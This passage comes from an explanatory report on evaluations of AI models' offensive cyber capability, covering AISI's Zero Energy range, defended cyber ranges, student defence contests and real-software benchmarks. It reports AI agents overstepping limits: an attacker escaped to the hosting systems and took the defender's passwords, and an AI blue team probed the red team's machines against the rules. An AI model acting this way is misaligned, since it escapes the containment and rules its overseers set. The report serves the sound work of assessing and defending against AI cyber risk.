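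AISI cautioned that the delay might change. GLM-5.2 had matched models from before the April 2026 jump, and nobody yet knew whether open-weight models would make a similar jump as quickly.

### Zero Energy, a network without a planted route

By April AISI could see that its undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they could not distinguish between the strongest models, and it promised harder ones. The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and published its results on 1 December 2026.

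SpecterOps helped build the network, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The network has separate sections for corporate work, management and research. Its protections include security software on individual computers, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and a dedicated machine for the most sensitive administrative work. AISI instructed the model to gain administrative control of the research section and gave it no further guidance.

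The most important change from The Last Ones is that the builders tried to leave no path through the network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the models found paths that the builders had not intentionally placed there.

This made the test harder to interpret before any model had solved it. If all the models had failed, AISI could not have known whether they lacked skill or the network had no usable weakness. Two OpenAI models then showed that the range could be solved. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed every time. Because the range was solvable, those failures are some evidence of limited ability, though AISI thinks the model might have succeeded with more time,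 more tokens or different instructions.

| Results published | Model | Range | Attempts that solved it | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none | |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | |
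| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none | |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed | |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | |

The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their scores. They treated the network as a research problem, forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The models could not have been recalling a published solution, because nobody had written one for this new network, which they were the first to attempt.

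The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve attempts took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines used this time, including *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The median attempt took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra was slower and more expensive, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429.

Some reports contrasted the five hours the attack took with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) pointed out that this compares passing a test with building one. A fair comparison would use the time skilled people need to attack the same network.

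GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens, within the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts in April. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones, though it cannot say by how much. A larger token budget therefore cannot explain most of the improvement.

### The limits of the Zero Energy result

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do. The GPT-6.2 Astra model it examined between 10 and 13 November was a pre-release version. OpenAI told *The Guardian* that it had since launched the model with tighter safeguards on higher-risk cyber work and extra vetting for people who want broader access. According to Thesis9, OpenAI offers a version with fewer refusals only through its Daybreak programme, where it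 still monitors users. Zero Energy did not test whether a determined attacker could get around those protections. Its results are most relevant to people who don't face the protections, such as a thief who has stolen the model or, later, the user of an equally capable open-weight model.

Unlike The Last Ones, this network had security software running automatically on its computers, but no person or AI system investigated the alerts or tried to remove the intruder. AISI concluded that the test could not show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access, or cause harm on a live network. The median attempt lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a good chance to intervene, but the fastest was short enough to finish in a single night. Tests with active defenders are needed to find out how much difference they would make.

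Other features of the range may have made it easier to attack than a real network with similar protections. The builders turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked security updates issued from September 2026 onwards, although the test took place in November. Many real companies are at least as far behind on updates, so this was not unrealistic, but it made the range an imperfect example of a well-kept network.

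Zero Energy was also small. It had no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that accumulates in most organisations. AISI noted that a network without cloud services is unusual today. It is hard to judge whether this simplicity made the network easier or harder to attack. A simple network is easier for an attacker to understand, but it has fewer openings, such as the staff mistakes and unmaintained machines that attackers often exploit.

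The most awkward limit was a misconfiguration that let the models reach the company's protected internal systems directly. AISI had intended them to start outside those systems and break into outward-facing machines first. The models still had no login details, but they had the equivalent of a foothold. Thesis9 reports that AISI described this as a position of assumed compromise, the security profession's term for a test that begins with the attacker already inside.

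The test shows that the two Astra models could start with some internal access and take control of a carefully protected part of the network. Because of the mistake, they did not have to break in from outside, so the result is much weaker evidence that they could have done so. The head start was not enough by itself, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. Real attackers often get their first access from a stolen password or a careless employee, so many professional tests also begin with internal access.

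The builders' checks missed the error on Zero Energy, which made the results harder to interpret. The error harmed nobody outside the range, because AISI had turned off internet access throughout. Anthropic's incidents began with a similar mistake but without that protection. AISI had seen the danger itself in July, when a model it was testing with internet access reached a real software project.

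Zero Energy may also understate what the models can do. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" and, according to Zorz, thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a person guiding the model could each improve the results. The tests did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, and neither did the NATO exercises.

### What the institute and the NCSC concluded

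AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's decision to place GPT-6.2 Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in OpenAI's classification of dangerous capabilities. A model qualifies for that level if it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from beginning to end, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High", which fits its failure on Zero Energy.

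The range fits the second of these tests well but not completely. Given only a goal, the models worked out new attacks on a network that specialists had tried to secure. But the misconfiguration let them skip part of the beginning of the attack, and nobody was monitoring the network, which left it less well protected than its design suggests. AISI's result therefore supports OpenAI's rating but is not enough to establish it.

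The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose text was more careful than its title. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the NCSC called the result a significant step up but said that people should not take it as "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today". It thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that do not meet the government's basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable.

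The judgement about weaker networks is easy to justify, because a model that can take over a network that specialists spent five months securing can probably take over many that nobody has secured properly, at least once it has a foothold. Zero Energy gives less support to the expectation that defenders could detect the attacks, since nobody there was trying to detect them. That expectation may well be right, but it rests on the NCSC's wider experience. Detection also helps only if somebody responds before the attacker has finished.

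The NCSC told organisations that their cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. It advised them to disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet, and to install security updates within hours rather than days. It also said they should replace or remove old internet-facing systems that they cannot update or monitor, and until then assume an attacker may already be inside them. For the rest of the network, it recommended stronger login methods, tested backups and practice in responding to incidents. The NCSC acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

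Much of this advice concerns the boundary between a company and the internet, which Zero Energy tested less than any other part of an attack. The result can still support the advice, because if an intruder with a capable model is hard to stop once inside, keeping intruders out and noticing them early become more valuable. But the range does not measure how much a smaller boundary would slow such a model down.

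The NCSC also expected open-weight models to reach comparable capability during 2027. If AISI's delay of four to seven months is counted from GPT-6.2 Astra's launch in mid-November 2026, they would do so between March and June 2027. The NCSC's less specific date seems wiser, given AISI's doubts about whether the delay will hold after a sudden jump in capability.

### What AISI will test next

After models solved Zero Energy on its first use, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign that progress is slowing. One practical difficulty for AISI is that a range takes months to build and may be too easy by the time it is ready.

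Zero Energy can still be used to compare models that succeed every time, because they may differ in how much time and money they need. GPT-6.2 Astra was almost three times as fast as its predecessor and cost less than half as much. AISI plans to test other companies' models on the range, which will give the first direct comparison there between OpenAI's models and their rivals.

The next version will also remove the ambiguity that the misconfiguration caused, because AISI will run it from two starting points, one outside the network and one with a foothold inside. If models succeed from the inside but usually fail from the outside, the result will directly support the NCSC's emphasis on the boundary. If they succeed from both, a well-kept boundary will not be enough, and defence will depend much more on detecting intruders in time.

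## Tests in which defenders fight back

AISI's ranges had no active defender and, at most, automatic security software. An active defender makes the attacker's job different as well as harder. The defender may close an open route within hours, one careless step can end the attack, and an attacker who loses access has to find another way in.

*CyberPersistBench* (2026) tested whether AI agents that had broken into a system could keep their access. Across 128 tasks, turning on the systems' built-in security controls lowered the agents' success rates by 13.3 to 29.7 percentage points, to between 5.5% and 13.3%. The agents often mistook a block for an ordinary error and retried the command with small changes. Built-in controls only apply fixed rules, whereas an active defender can notice a pattern, guess the attacker's goal and act before the attacker reaches it.

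### Matches between AI teams

The simplest test with an active defender is an attack-and-defence competition, in which every team runs the same flawed services and must repair its own while attacking the others'. At the finals of the DEF CON hacking contest, according to SRLabs (2025), teams earn points for capturing opponents' flags, defending their own services and keeping those services fully working. The last rule discourages teams from switching off their services to stop attacks.

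That rule made a large difference when Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between AI teams. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Across the 46 team performances, defenders repaired at least one weakness in 54.3% of cases, while attackers got into the opposing machine in 28.3%. But defenders made a repair while keeping their services fully available in only 23.9% of cases, and they also kept the attacker out for the whole match in only 15.2%.

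Balassone and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between attack and defence under the two stricter definitions, and presented this as evidence against the idea that AI favours attackers. The results don't support much of a conclusion either way. Under the strictest definition, attackers succeeded almost twice as often as defenders, but 46 performances are too few to tell whether that was chance. The difficulty of the machines also varied. A defence counted as complete even if the opposing attacker had found nothing, so some defenders may have been credited with success only because the attacker failed.

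Nobody can rerun these matches because the company Hack The Box has closed the platform it ran them on. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) later matched one AI team against two opponents on ten machines. This design is better because it can show how much a team's record depends on its opponent.

### Dynamic Cyber Ranges

Those matches involved single machines. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put AI attackers and defenders on whole simulated networks. They first let the attacker work alone on two Hack The Box training labs, eight networks from a research platform called MHBench, and two ranges from CYBER RANGES, a company with military and government customers. The attacker did worst on MHBench, where it captured 41% of the flags, and best on the two commercial ranges, where it gained full control.

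The next tests added defenders to two of the MHBench networks and to both commercial ranges. The attacker was always Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own hardware. The defenders had administrator access to the machines they guarded. On the commercial ranges they also had a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

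| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without defenders | Attacker's result with defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, 6 machines | One machine guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| MHBench, 6 machines | All machines guarded | 6 of 6 flags | 0 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | One machine guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| MHBench, 30 machines | All machines guarded | 20 of 30 flags | 0 |
| Commercial range, one company | Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 of 13 |
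| Commercial range, one company | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 of 13 |
| Commercial range, two organisations | Opus 4.6 | Full control | 0 |
| Commercial range, two organisations | alias2-mini | Full control | 0 |

The study's headline result is that defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but its tables include worse results for the defenders. The tables cover 20 defended set-ups, 16 on MHBench and four on the commercial ranges, apparently with one run of each. The attacker got nothing in ten of them and took between 46% and 85% of the flags or machines in the other ten. The 55% figure seems to come from the one-company range, where the attacker took six machines, compared with eleven when the range was undefended.

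Some of the zeros are also less impressive than they look. On the 30-machine network, the defenders blocked connections so broadly that nobody could reach any of the servers. Their instructions were to keep services running, but the study doesn't score whether they did. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a defence as fake if the attack failed only because the service no longer worked. By that standard, all four zeros on this network would probably count as failed defences.

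The zeros on the two-organisation range are hard to interpret because the runs differed in length. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions to take full control, and it gained only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The testers ended the defended runs after about five and seven hours, when the attacker had stopped making progress. In the shorter defended run, alias2-mini did not detect the attack and put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the network's firewalls. The attacker still failed, mainly because the range already had strong passwords and limits on repeated login attempts.

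Most of the researchers work for CYBER RANGES or for Alias Robotics, which makes alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents. Both companies would benefit if customers believed that undefended ranges were obsolete and that a small private model could protect a network. The study declares no competing interests, which is hard to reconcile with these affiliations. It describes alias2-mini's failures in detail, but its abstract and conclusion emphasize the model's successes more.

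The small number of runs is a more serious problem than the conflict of interest. The study acknowledges that single runs are not enough because defenders' behaviour varies from run to run. It provides good evidence that a defender can stop Opus 4.6 on these networks, but not good evidence of how often one would.

### The western regional finals of March 2026

In the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American student contest, university teams run a simulated company's network while experienced human attackers try to break into it. Regional winners go on to a national final. As in Locked Shields, keeping intruders out is only part of the score.

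*Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, by a red team member writing as Qweary (2026), describes the western regional finals, known as WRCCDC, held on 27 and 28 March 2026. Eight of the nine blue teams consisted of students, and the other consisted of 30 to 40 Claude agents entered by two Anthropic research fellows. Teams earned points for keeping services running and completing business tasks set by the organisers, and lost points when the red team's attacks on them succeeded. The AI team came fifth.

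That placing, and almost everything else known about the AI team's performance there, comes from Qweary. Neither the organisers nor Anthropic's fellows appear to have published their own accounts. Qweary wasn't neutral, having built Swarnam, the AI attack system that some of the red team used, and asked Anthropic to pay for the red team's use of Claude. At least one of Qweary's claims is wrong. Qweary describes the AI team as probably the first in a live competition of this kind, but Anthropic had entered Claude in the same regional a year earlier, when it came sixth of nine.

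The AI team's move up one place in a year is weak evidence of progress, because the students, attackers and network had all changed. In 2026 Anthropic also gave each student team $100 of Claude use, so the AI team was competing against students who had AI too. In both years the organisers excused the AI team from defending physical devices such as cameras.

It finished fifth, but its performance was uneven. According to Qweary, it kept fewer services running than most student teams. It probably answered more of the business tasks than all the other teams combined, but the organisers judged over half of its answers nonsensical, invented or incomplete. A company would have to pay somebody to separate the good answers from the bad ones.

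On the second day, the AI team printed a boastful letter to the red team, which replied with a message suggesting that some of the AI team's files and services were not what they seemed. Another attacker then took down the AI team's router. As the services came back, the AI team began shutting them off again, apparently to remove intrusions that weren't there, and lost much time before it stopped. Qweary plausibly thinks the red team's reply caused this, but the router failure had also given the agents a reason to suspect an intrusion, and nobody repeated the episode without the reply.

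The event also nearly provided the comparison missing from the NATO exercises, between human attackers with and without AI. Of the red team's eight student volunteers, four used Swarnam and four did not. Qweary calls the difference in output "immense" but gives no figures for the two groups and does not say how the students were divided. Qweary reports personally submitting more than 30 successful findings on the first day, compared with five to ten in a whole event before. Better tools probably explain part of that increase, but a year's experience and a network with nearly twice as many services to attack as at earlier events that season may also have contributed.

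NECCDC's *Regionals Debrief* (2026), the closing slides of another regional, names Claude the red team's most valuable player. The award shows that experienced attackers found the model useful, but not how much it helped.

### The national final

More sources cover the national final of 24 and 25 April 2026, where ten student teams and another Claude team competed. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) credits the winners with sustained performance in technical defence, keeping services running and responding to business problems. The Claude team, which had up to 32 agents, finished seventh of 11 against teams of eight students, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* report.

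The Claude team's attackers were two experienced professionals who also used Claude. They gave their agents narrow tasks and watched for serious mistakes. One agent broke into a newly changed machine while its operator was out buying lunch. Another attacker's agent began installing malicious software on its operator's computer to study the software. AI made the red team much faster, but experienced people chose the targets and caught many of the errors.

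These placings show that in spring 2026 an all-AI team could compete well against good students for two days, but did not match the best of them. Much stronger models came out later that year.

### Detection, noise and the race to repair

Only a test with a defender can show whether anyone would notice an attack and whether noticing it would help. Dynamic Cyber Ranges suggests that early detection can help very little. On the one-company range, alias2-mini spotted the attacker after about 20 minutes as defender, and Opus 4.6 did so after about two hours. But alias2-mini left the network's passwords unchanged, and four hours in it locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker took as many machines against alias2-mini as it had with no defender, in about the same time. Opus 4.6 had changed the passwords. The attacker still eventually took control, but the attack took 12 hours instead of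 four and reached about half as many machines.

On this range, how well defenders responded mattered more than how quickly they detected attacks, although the NCSC expects companies to be able to detect AI attacks.

A defender can sometimes win without detecting the attacker. On the MHBench networks with no defender, the attacker captured its first flag after 22 to 29 minutes. Defenders usually finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes, and alias2-mini within five. When they covered every machine, they closed the weaknesses before the attacker could use them. Even a poor defence delayed the attacker. When one defender guarded a single machine on the smaller network, the attacker went around it but took 38 to 53 minutes to capture its first flag.

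When a defender is active, a noisy attacker also risks being blocked. On the two-organisation range, the attacker's activity produced 4,157 alerts in 32 minutes, and 16 minutes later the Opus 4.6 defender had blocked it. The attacker tried for the next six hours to get back in and failed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues had told the attacker to be stealthy, and they concede that its noisiness probably made their defenders look better than they were.

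Defenders also have to recover from attacks. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) reports that the university's students, who came sixth in the national final, lost their main identity systems, which control who can log in, and had to rebuild them from scratch while business requests kept arriving. Qweary's *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026) describes, from the attackers' side, a contest with the team that finished sixth. For most of the event, that team restored an essential service every time the attackers took it down, once in about an hour. But the attackers had kept some of their access in reserve on the first day, and it still worked on the second. A test that stops when the attacker first reaches the goal would have missed both the defenders' recovery and the attackers' continued access.

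Long contests also expose weaknesses that short tests cannot. In the 2025 regional, one server displayed an animated aquarium to everyone who connected. Each time Claude connected, the pictures of fish filled its context window and it lost track of the login attempt. Anthropic reported that Claude never got onto that server.

Adding defenders also makes a test harder to contain. When defenders blocked the attacker in Dynamic Cyber Ranges, it turned to the systems that hosted the range and to the defender's machine. In one run it found the defender's instructions, including passwords, on a computer that the two agents shared. The researchers then separated the agents and wrote explicit limits into the attacker's instructions. Defenders can overstep too. Qweary reports that the AI blue team at WRCCDC broke the rules by probing the red team's machines, and the organisers had to intervene. Both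 incidents stayed inside purpose-built environments, but they are a reason to isolate a defended range more carefully than an undefended one. Written limits are a weaker protection than isolation because they depend on the agent following them.

### One attacker, two defenders

Suppose an AI attacker has to complete five stages to reach its goal, and would always succeed if nobody interfered. A tester runs this same attacker against two defenders. The alert defender has a 40% chance of catching and removing the attacker at each stage, and the slow one has a 10% chance. The attacker's chance of getting through all five stages is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, against the alert defender and 0.9⁵, or about 59%, against the slow one.

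Suppose another laboratory tests a clumsier attacker. At each stage, the alert defender would catch it 50% of the time and the slow defender 15% of the time.

| | Alert defender | Slow defender |
|---|---|---|
| Careful attacker | 8% | 59% |
| Clumsy attacker | 3% | 44% |

If the first laboratory uses only the alert defender and the second uses only the slow one, they will publish scores of 8% and 44%, and the clumsy attacker will seem far more dangerous than the other one. The ranking is correct only when both attackers face the same defender. Without a defender, both would score 100%, and the test couldn't distinguish them.

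By the standard formula, even a fair comparison would need about 180 attempts by each attacker to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 59% and 44%. Against the alert defender, it would need about twice as many, because both attackers nearly always fail. A useful test therefore needs a defender who is neither too strong nor too weak for the attackers being compared.

Human competitions cannot provide 180 equal attempts, because organisers can reset the machines but the people remember what happened. Organisers and attackers also change the conditions during the event. According to Qweary, the leader of the WRCCDC red team could raise or lower the pressure on particular teams, and after the first day an official asked attackers to report only findings that were new, creative or especially damaging. At the national final, each blue team faced its own small group of attackers,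 so its placing depended partly on which group it drew. Anthropic said that in a 2025 qualifier, where Claude came tenth of 28, the attackers had gone easier on Claude than on the human teams.

AI defenders are easier to hold constant if testers keep using the same version. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues consider it an advantage that a defended range stays difficult because attackers and defenders improve together. This would help AISI, whose ranges become too easy within months. But if both sides improve at the same rate, the attacker's score stays flat even though the attacker has improved. Testers could run each new attacker against a fixed set of older defenders to measure its progress, and against the newest defender to see which side is ahead.

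*ACEA* (2026), a system for testing attacks on language models, offers another way to measure attack and defence separately. Because a blocked attack would otherwise leave no record of its strength, the system shows each blocked message to a copy of the target and scores the reply without delivering it. The tester learns both what the attack would have done and whether the defence stopped it.

This is harder on a network, because an attack takes hundreds of steps, each of which depends on the response to the one before. Testers could still copy the range at the moment the defender removes the attacker, and let the attacker continue on the copy without a defender. If it reached its goal, that would show the defender had stopped a capable attacker. If it stalled anyway, as Opus 4.6 did on the two-organisation range while alias2-mini was looking elsewhere, the defender would deserve less credit.

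## Tests on real software and on live networks with permission

The matches, ranges and student competitions described so far all used networks set up to be attacked. The people who set up such a network also determine, sometimes unintentionally, how many ways into it there are. Testers can avoid this by choosing a target that exists for some other reason, such as a phone, a database or a university's network. They then do not know in advance whether the target has a usable weakness. If a model finds one, people outside the test may have the same weakness on their own machines.

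### FrontierCyber and GPT-6 Astra

FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of tests on real products, had 226 challenges when Irregular used it to test GPT-6 Astra. On each challenge, every model starts from the same position, with the same tools and budget, and succeeds by producing a hidden value that it can get only by reaching the goal. This makes it fair to compare two models even if they attack the product in different ways.

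Irregular plants no weaknesses, so it can only predict how hard a challenge is. It bases the prediction on factors such as how closely specialists have already examined the product, how strong the product's protections are, and how many steps an attack would probably take. It then rates each challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, compares the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on FrontierCyber, CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges. CyScenarioBench has ten multi-stage attack scenarios in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover from failures. The 22 Atomic Challenges each test a narrower skill.

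| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic Challenges, simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic Challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
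| Atomic Challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The difference in the FrontierCyber totals is large, and both models took the same version of the test. The difficulty bands are less convincing, because Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular acknowledges that any single prediction of difficulty may be wrong and relies on the large number of challenges to even out the errors, but here whole bands came out in the wrong order. Astra's total is therefore a better guide to its ability than its 39% on the challenges Irregular expected to be hard.

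Astra's failure to solve any Elite challenges is also weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only seven. If Astra had an independent 30% chance of solving each one, it would still fail all seven about 8% of the time (0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08).

The evasion score, which measures how well a model gets past security defences, is the only one that barely changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 Atomic Challenges at least once. Since it averaged 100% in the other two skills, both challenges it never solved must have been evasion tasks. A model that has become much better at breaking in but barely better at hiding should be easier to catch than you would expect from its other scores. But the 22 tasks cover three skills, so the evasion score may be based on only a few tasks, and the lack of progress might be specific to those.

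### Two verdicts on well-protected products

Irregular saw no successful attacks by Astra on fully hardened targets, meaning products with all their protections in place. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), however, the company's own specialists tested the model in a laboratory on widely used, well-protected software, including a browser and the core of an operating system, and Astra found zero-days in both and used them to take control. The specialists monitored safety and checked the results but were not allowed to offer ideas, so Astra worked autonomously.

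OpenAI let Astra use the web, set it to very high reasoning effort, and allowed up to 64 additional agents to work under it. Irregular's tests had no connection to the public internet, and its assessment does not state the model's budget. The targets may also have differed, since neither company names them. OpenAI describes successes on products it chose and gives no success rate, so its result shows that Astra can break into some hardened products, but not how many. The model's failures in Irregular's tests do not rule out success with a larger budget.

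OpenAI's browser test also shows that a laboratory copy of a real product can be easier to attack than the version people use. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, but the specialists then found that the copy lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Irregular deliberately switched off a layer of protection in one of its browser challenges, and it says that Astra's success there would not amount to a full takeover of an ordinary browser.

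### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University in China, combines real software with purpose-built networks, and the whole test is public for anyone to use. One half consists of 15 real web applications containing 110 flaws that an attacker could reach from outside. Of these flaws, 56 were already public, 18 were zero-days that the team had reported to the developers, and 36 were flaws that the team planted to make the models explore further. The other half consists of eight cyber ranges with 156 internal machines, of which 113 are decoys.

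Six AI systems attempted each part three times, with a limit of two hours per task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, with an average success rate of 16.1% on the web applications and 31.7% on the ranges. When the researchers told it the location and type of the web flaws, its success rate on the web applications rose to 33.0%. Detailed hints raised its success rate on the ranges to 46.3%. GPT-5.5 is older than both Sol and Astra, so these results are better evidence of which parts of an attack are difficult than of what current models can do.

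Finding the web flaws was a large part of the difficulty. GPT-5.5 detected 35% of the flaws two interactions from an application's starting page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. Its results also varied widely between attempts. In three attempts it found 31 different flaws, but only 17 of them more than once. A single run that finds few flaws is therefore weak evidence that a company's software is secure.

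Scoring is also a problem with real software. The scoring program gives credit only for flaws on the researchers' list, so that a model can't earn credit twice for one easy flaw. But nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real application. The models found several genuine flaws that were missing from the list, some of them zero-days, and got no credit for them, so the published score understates what they found.

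When security software in the ranges deleted the models' tools, the models could often alter the tools and continue. But they also repeatedly triggered decoys designed to reveal intruders and left warnings in the logs. This agrees with Irregular's finding that models are worse at evading detection than at other skills, although the two tests used different models.

### How ExploitBench wore out

A test built on published flaws gets easier as models learn about those flaws in training. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) shows how quickly this can happen. It uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable version and the official repair, so it knows where the flaw is and has to use that knowledge to take control of the program. Scoring is based on 16 separate achievements along the way, which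 show how far a failed attempt got.

In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached full control with 18 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench. None of the eight publicly available models reached full control in the main test, though GPT-5.5 did once with OpenAI's own supporting software. Anthropic welcomed ExploitBench as a harder test, because no earlier public one had been difficult enough to measure Mythos Preview. In June the research group Epoch AI still counted it among the tests on which models had room to improve. In September, less than four months after the test was introduced, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 78.5% for Sol and 100% for Astra.

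Those percentages are not directly comparable with the 18 out of 41 in May. OpenAI gives partial credit for results short of full control and combines five attempts at each flaw, whereas Lee and Brumley count only full control and combine three. Sol's 78.5% therefore does not mean that it took full control with that share of the flaws, although Astra's perfect score does mean that it took full control with all of them.

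OpenAI suspected that Astra's memory of published flaws had inflated that score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, then recalled a different published flaw in the same software and used it to take control. Remembering old flaws is useful to a real attacker whose target has not installed updates, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

To reduce the role of memory, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, down from 100% on the original. The drop may not be due entirely to memory, because the new version also uses different flaws, includes official releases of Chrome as targets, and judges models on whether they reach full control. OpenAI adds that some of the 20 flaws may not allow full control, so even a perfect attacker might score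 below 100%. The two scores show that the original test overstated how reliably Astra can exploit an unfamiliar flaw, but are not enough to determine how much of the overstatement came from memory.

Sol's main score on the new version was 5.5%, one-seventh of Astra's. OpenAI explains in a footnote that a limit of 300 turns per attempt had held Sol back. With fewer limits, Sol scored 11.5%, a little under a third of Astra's score.

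The new version will also become less useful as a test once later models have trained on descriptions of its flaws. Irregular faces the same problem with FrontierCyber, because a challenge that required a model to discover something new becomes easier once somebody publishes the answer. It therefore keeps fixed, dated versions of the test and compares models only on the same version at the same time. It would not compare a result from June with one from September, even if the challenges had not changed, so to measure progress it has to run the older model again alongside the newer one.

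### When a test produces a zero-day

A model tested only on known flaws may still find zero-days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra discovered two new flaws and used them in an attack during the rebuilt ExploitBench test, even though every task concerned a flaw that was already public. The models in AgentCyberRange also found zero-days they had not been asked to find. Testers who run a capable model on current software therefore need a plan for unexpected discoveries, whatever the test is designed to measure.

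Some tests look for such discoveries on purpose. In July 2026, *Introducing CatastropheBench* (Valentine, 2026) presented a test that gives AI agents the source code of current software and checks whether they can find their own way to take control of it. Valentine wrote that with any score above zero, "the benchmark stops being an evaluation and becomes an incident". By September, Irregular and OpenAI were reporting such discoveries among their ordinary results.

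Under responsible disclosure, the usual way of handling a newly discovered flaw, the finder tells the maker privately and keeps the details secret until the maker has repaired it. Irregular says it is doing this for everything Astra found on FrontierCyber, which included flaws in widely used software and mobile devices. Irregular describes the findings only in general terms because the flaws may still be present in products people use.

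After its specialists' tests on the browser and the operating system, OpenAI asked Astra to write reports on the flaws and suggest fixes. OpenAI promptly informed the makers of the flaws. It withheld the products' names, the exact set-ups and the attack methods. In September it was still disclosing the two zero-days from the rebuilt ExploitBench.

OpenAI disclosed equally little about Sandbox Bench, an internal test on 22 pieces of software resembling some that it uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws in the software were zero-days. Astra broke into 10 of the 22, while Sol broke into one. OpenAI says it does not depend on this kind of software alone for security and has further layers of isolation around it. The result is still relevant to the safety of testing itself, because some of the software resembled tools that control what a program may send to the outside world.

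Responsible disclosure takes time because the maker has to prepare a fix and every user has to install it. Until then, a leak of the test's records would be dangerous. Irregular does not say how many zero-days Astra found or when it expects fixes. Publishing both would help outsiders judge the risk without helping an attacker much.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Lee and Brumley could publish complete records of the public models' attempts because V8's developers had already fixed all 41 flaws. Irregular cannot yet do the same for its zero-days, so readers have to trust its account of what Astra did. It could release more once those flaws are fixed.

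Liu and colleagues were less cautious about the further zero-days that the models found during the tests. Their ethics statement does not mention these flaws, and elsewhere the paper names a popular product that contained one. They did report the 18 zero-days in their dataset to the developers before including them, and sometimes waited for a repair.

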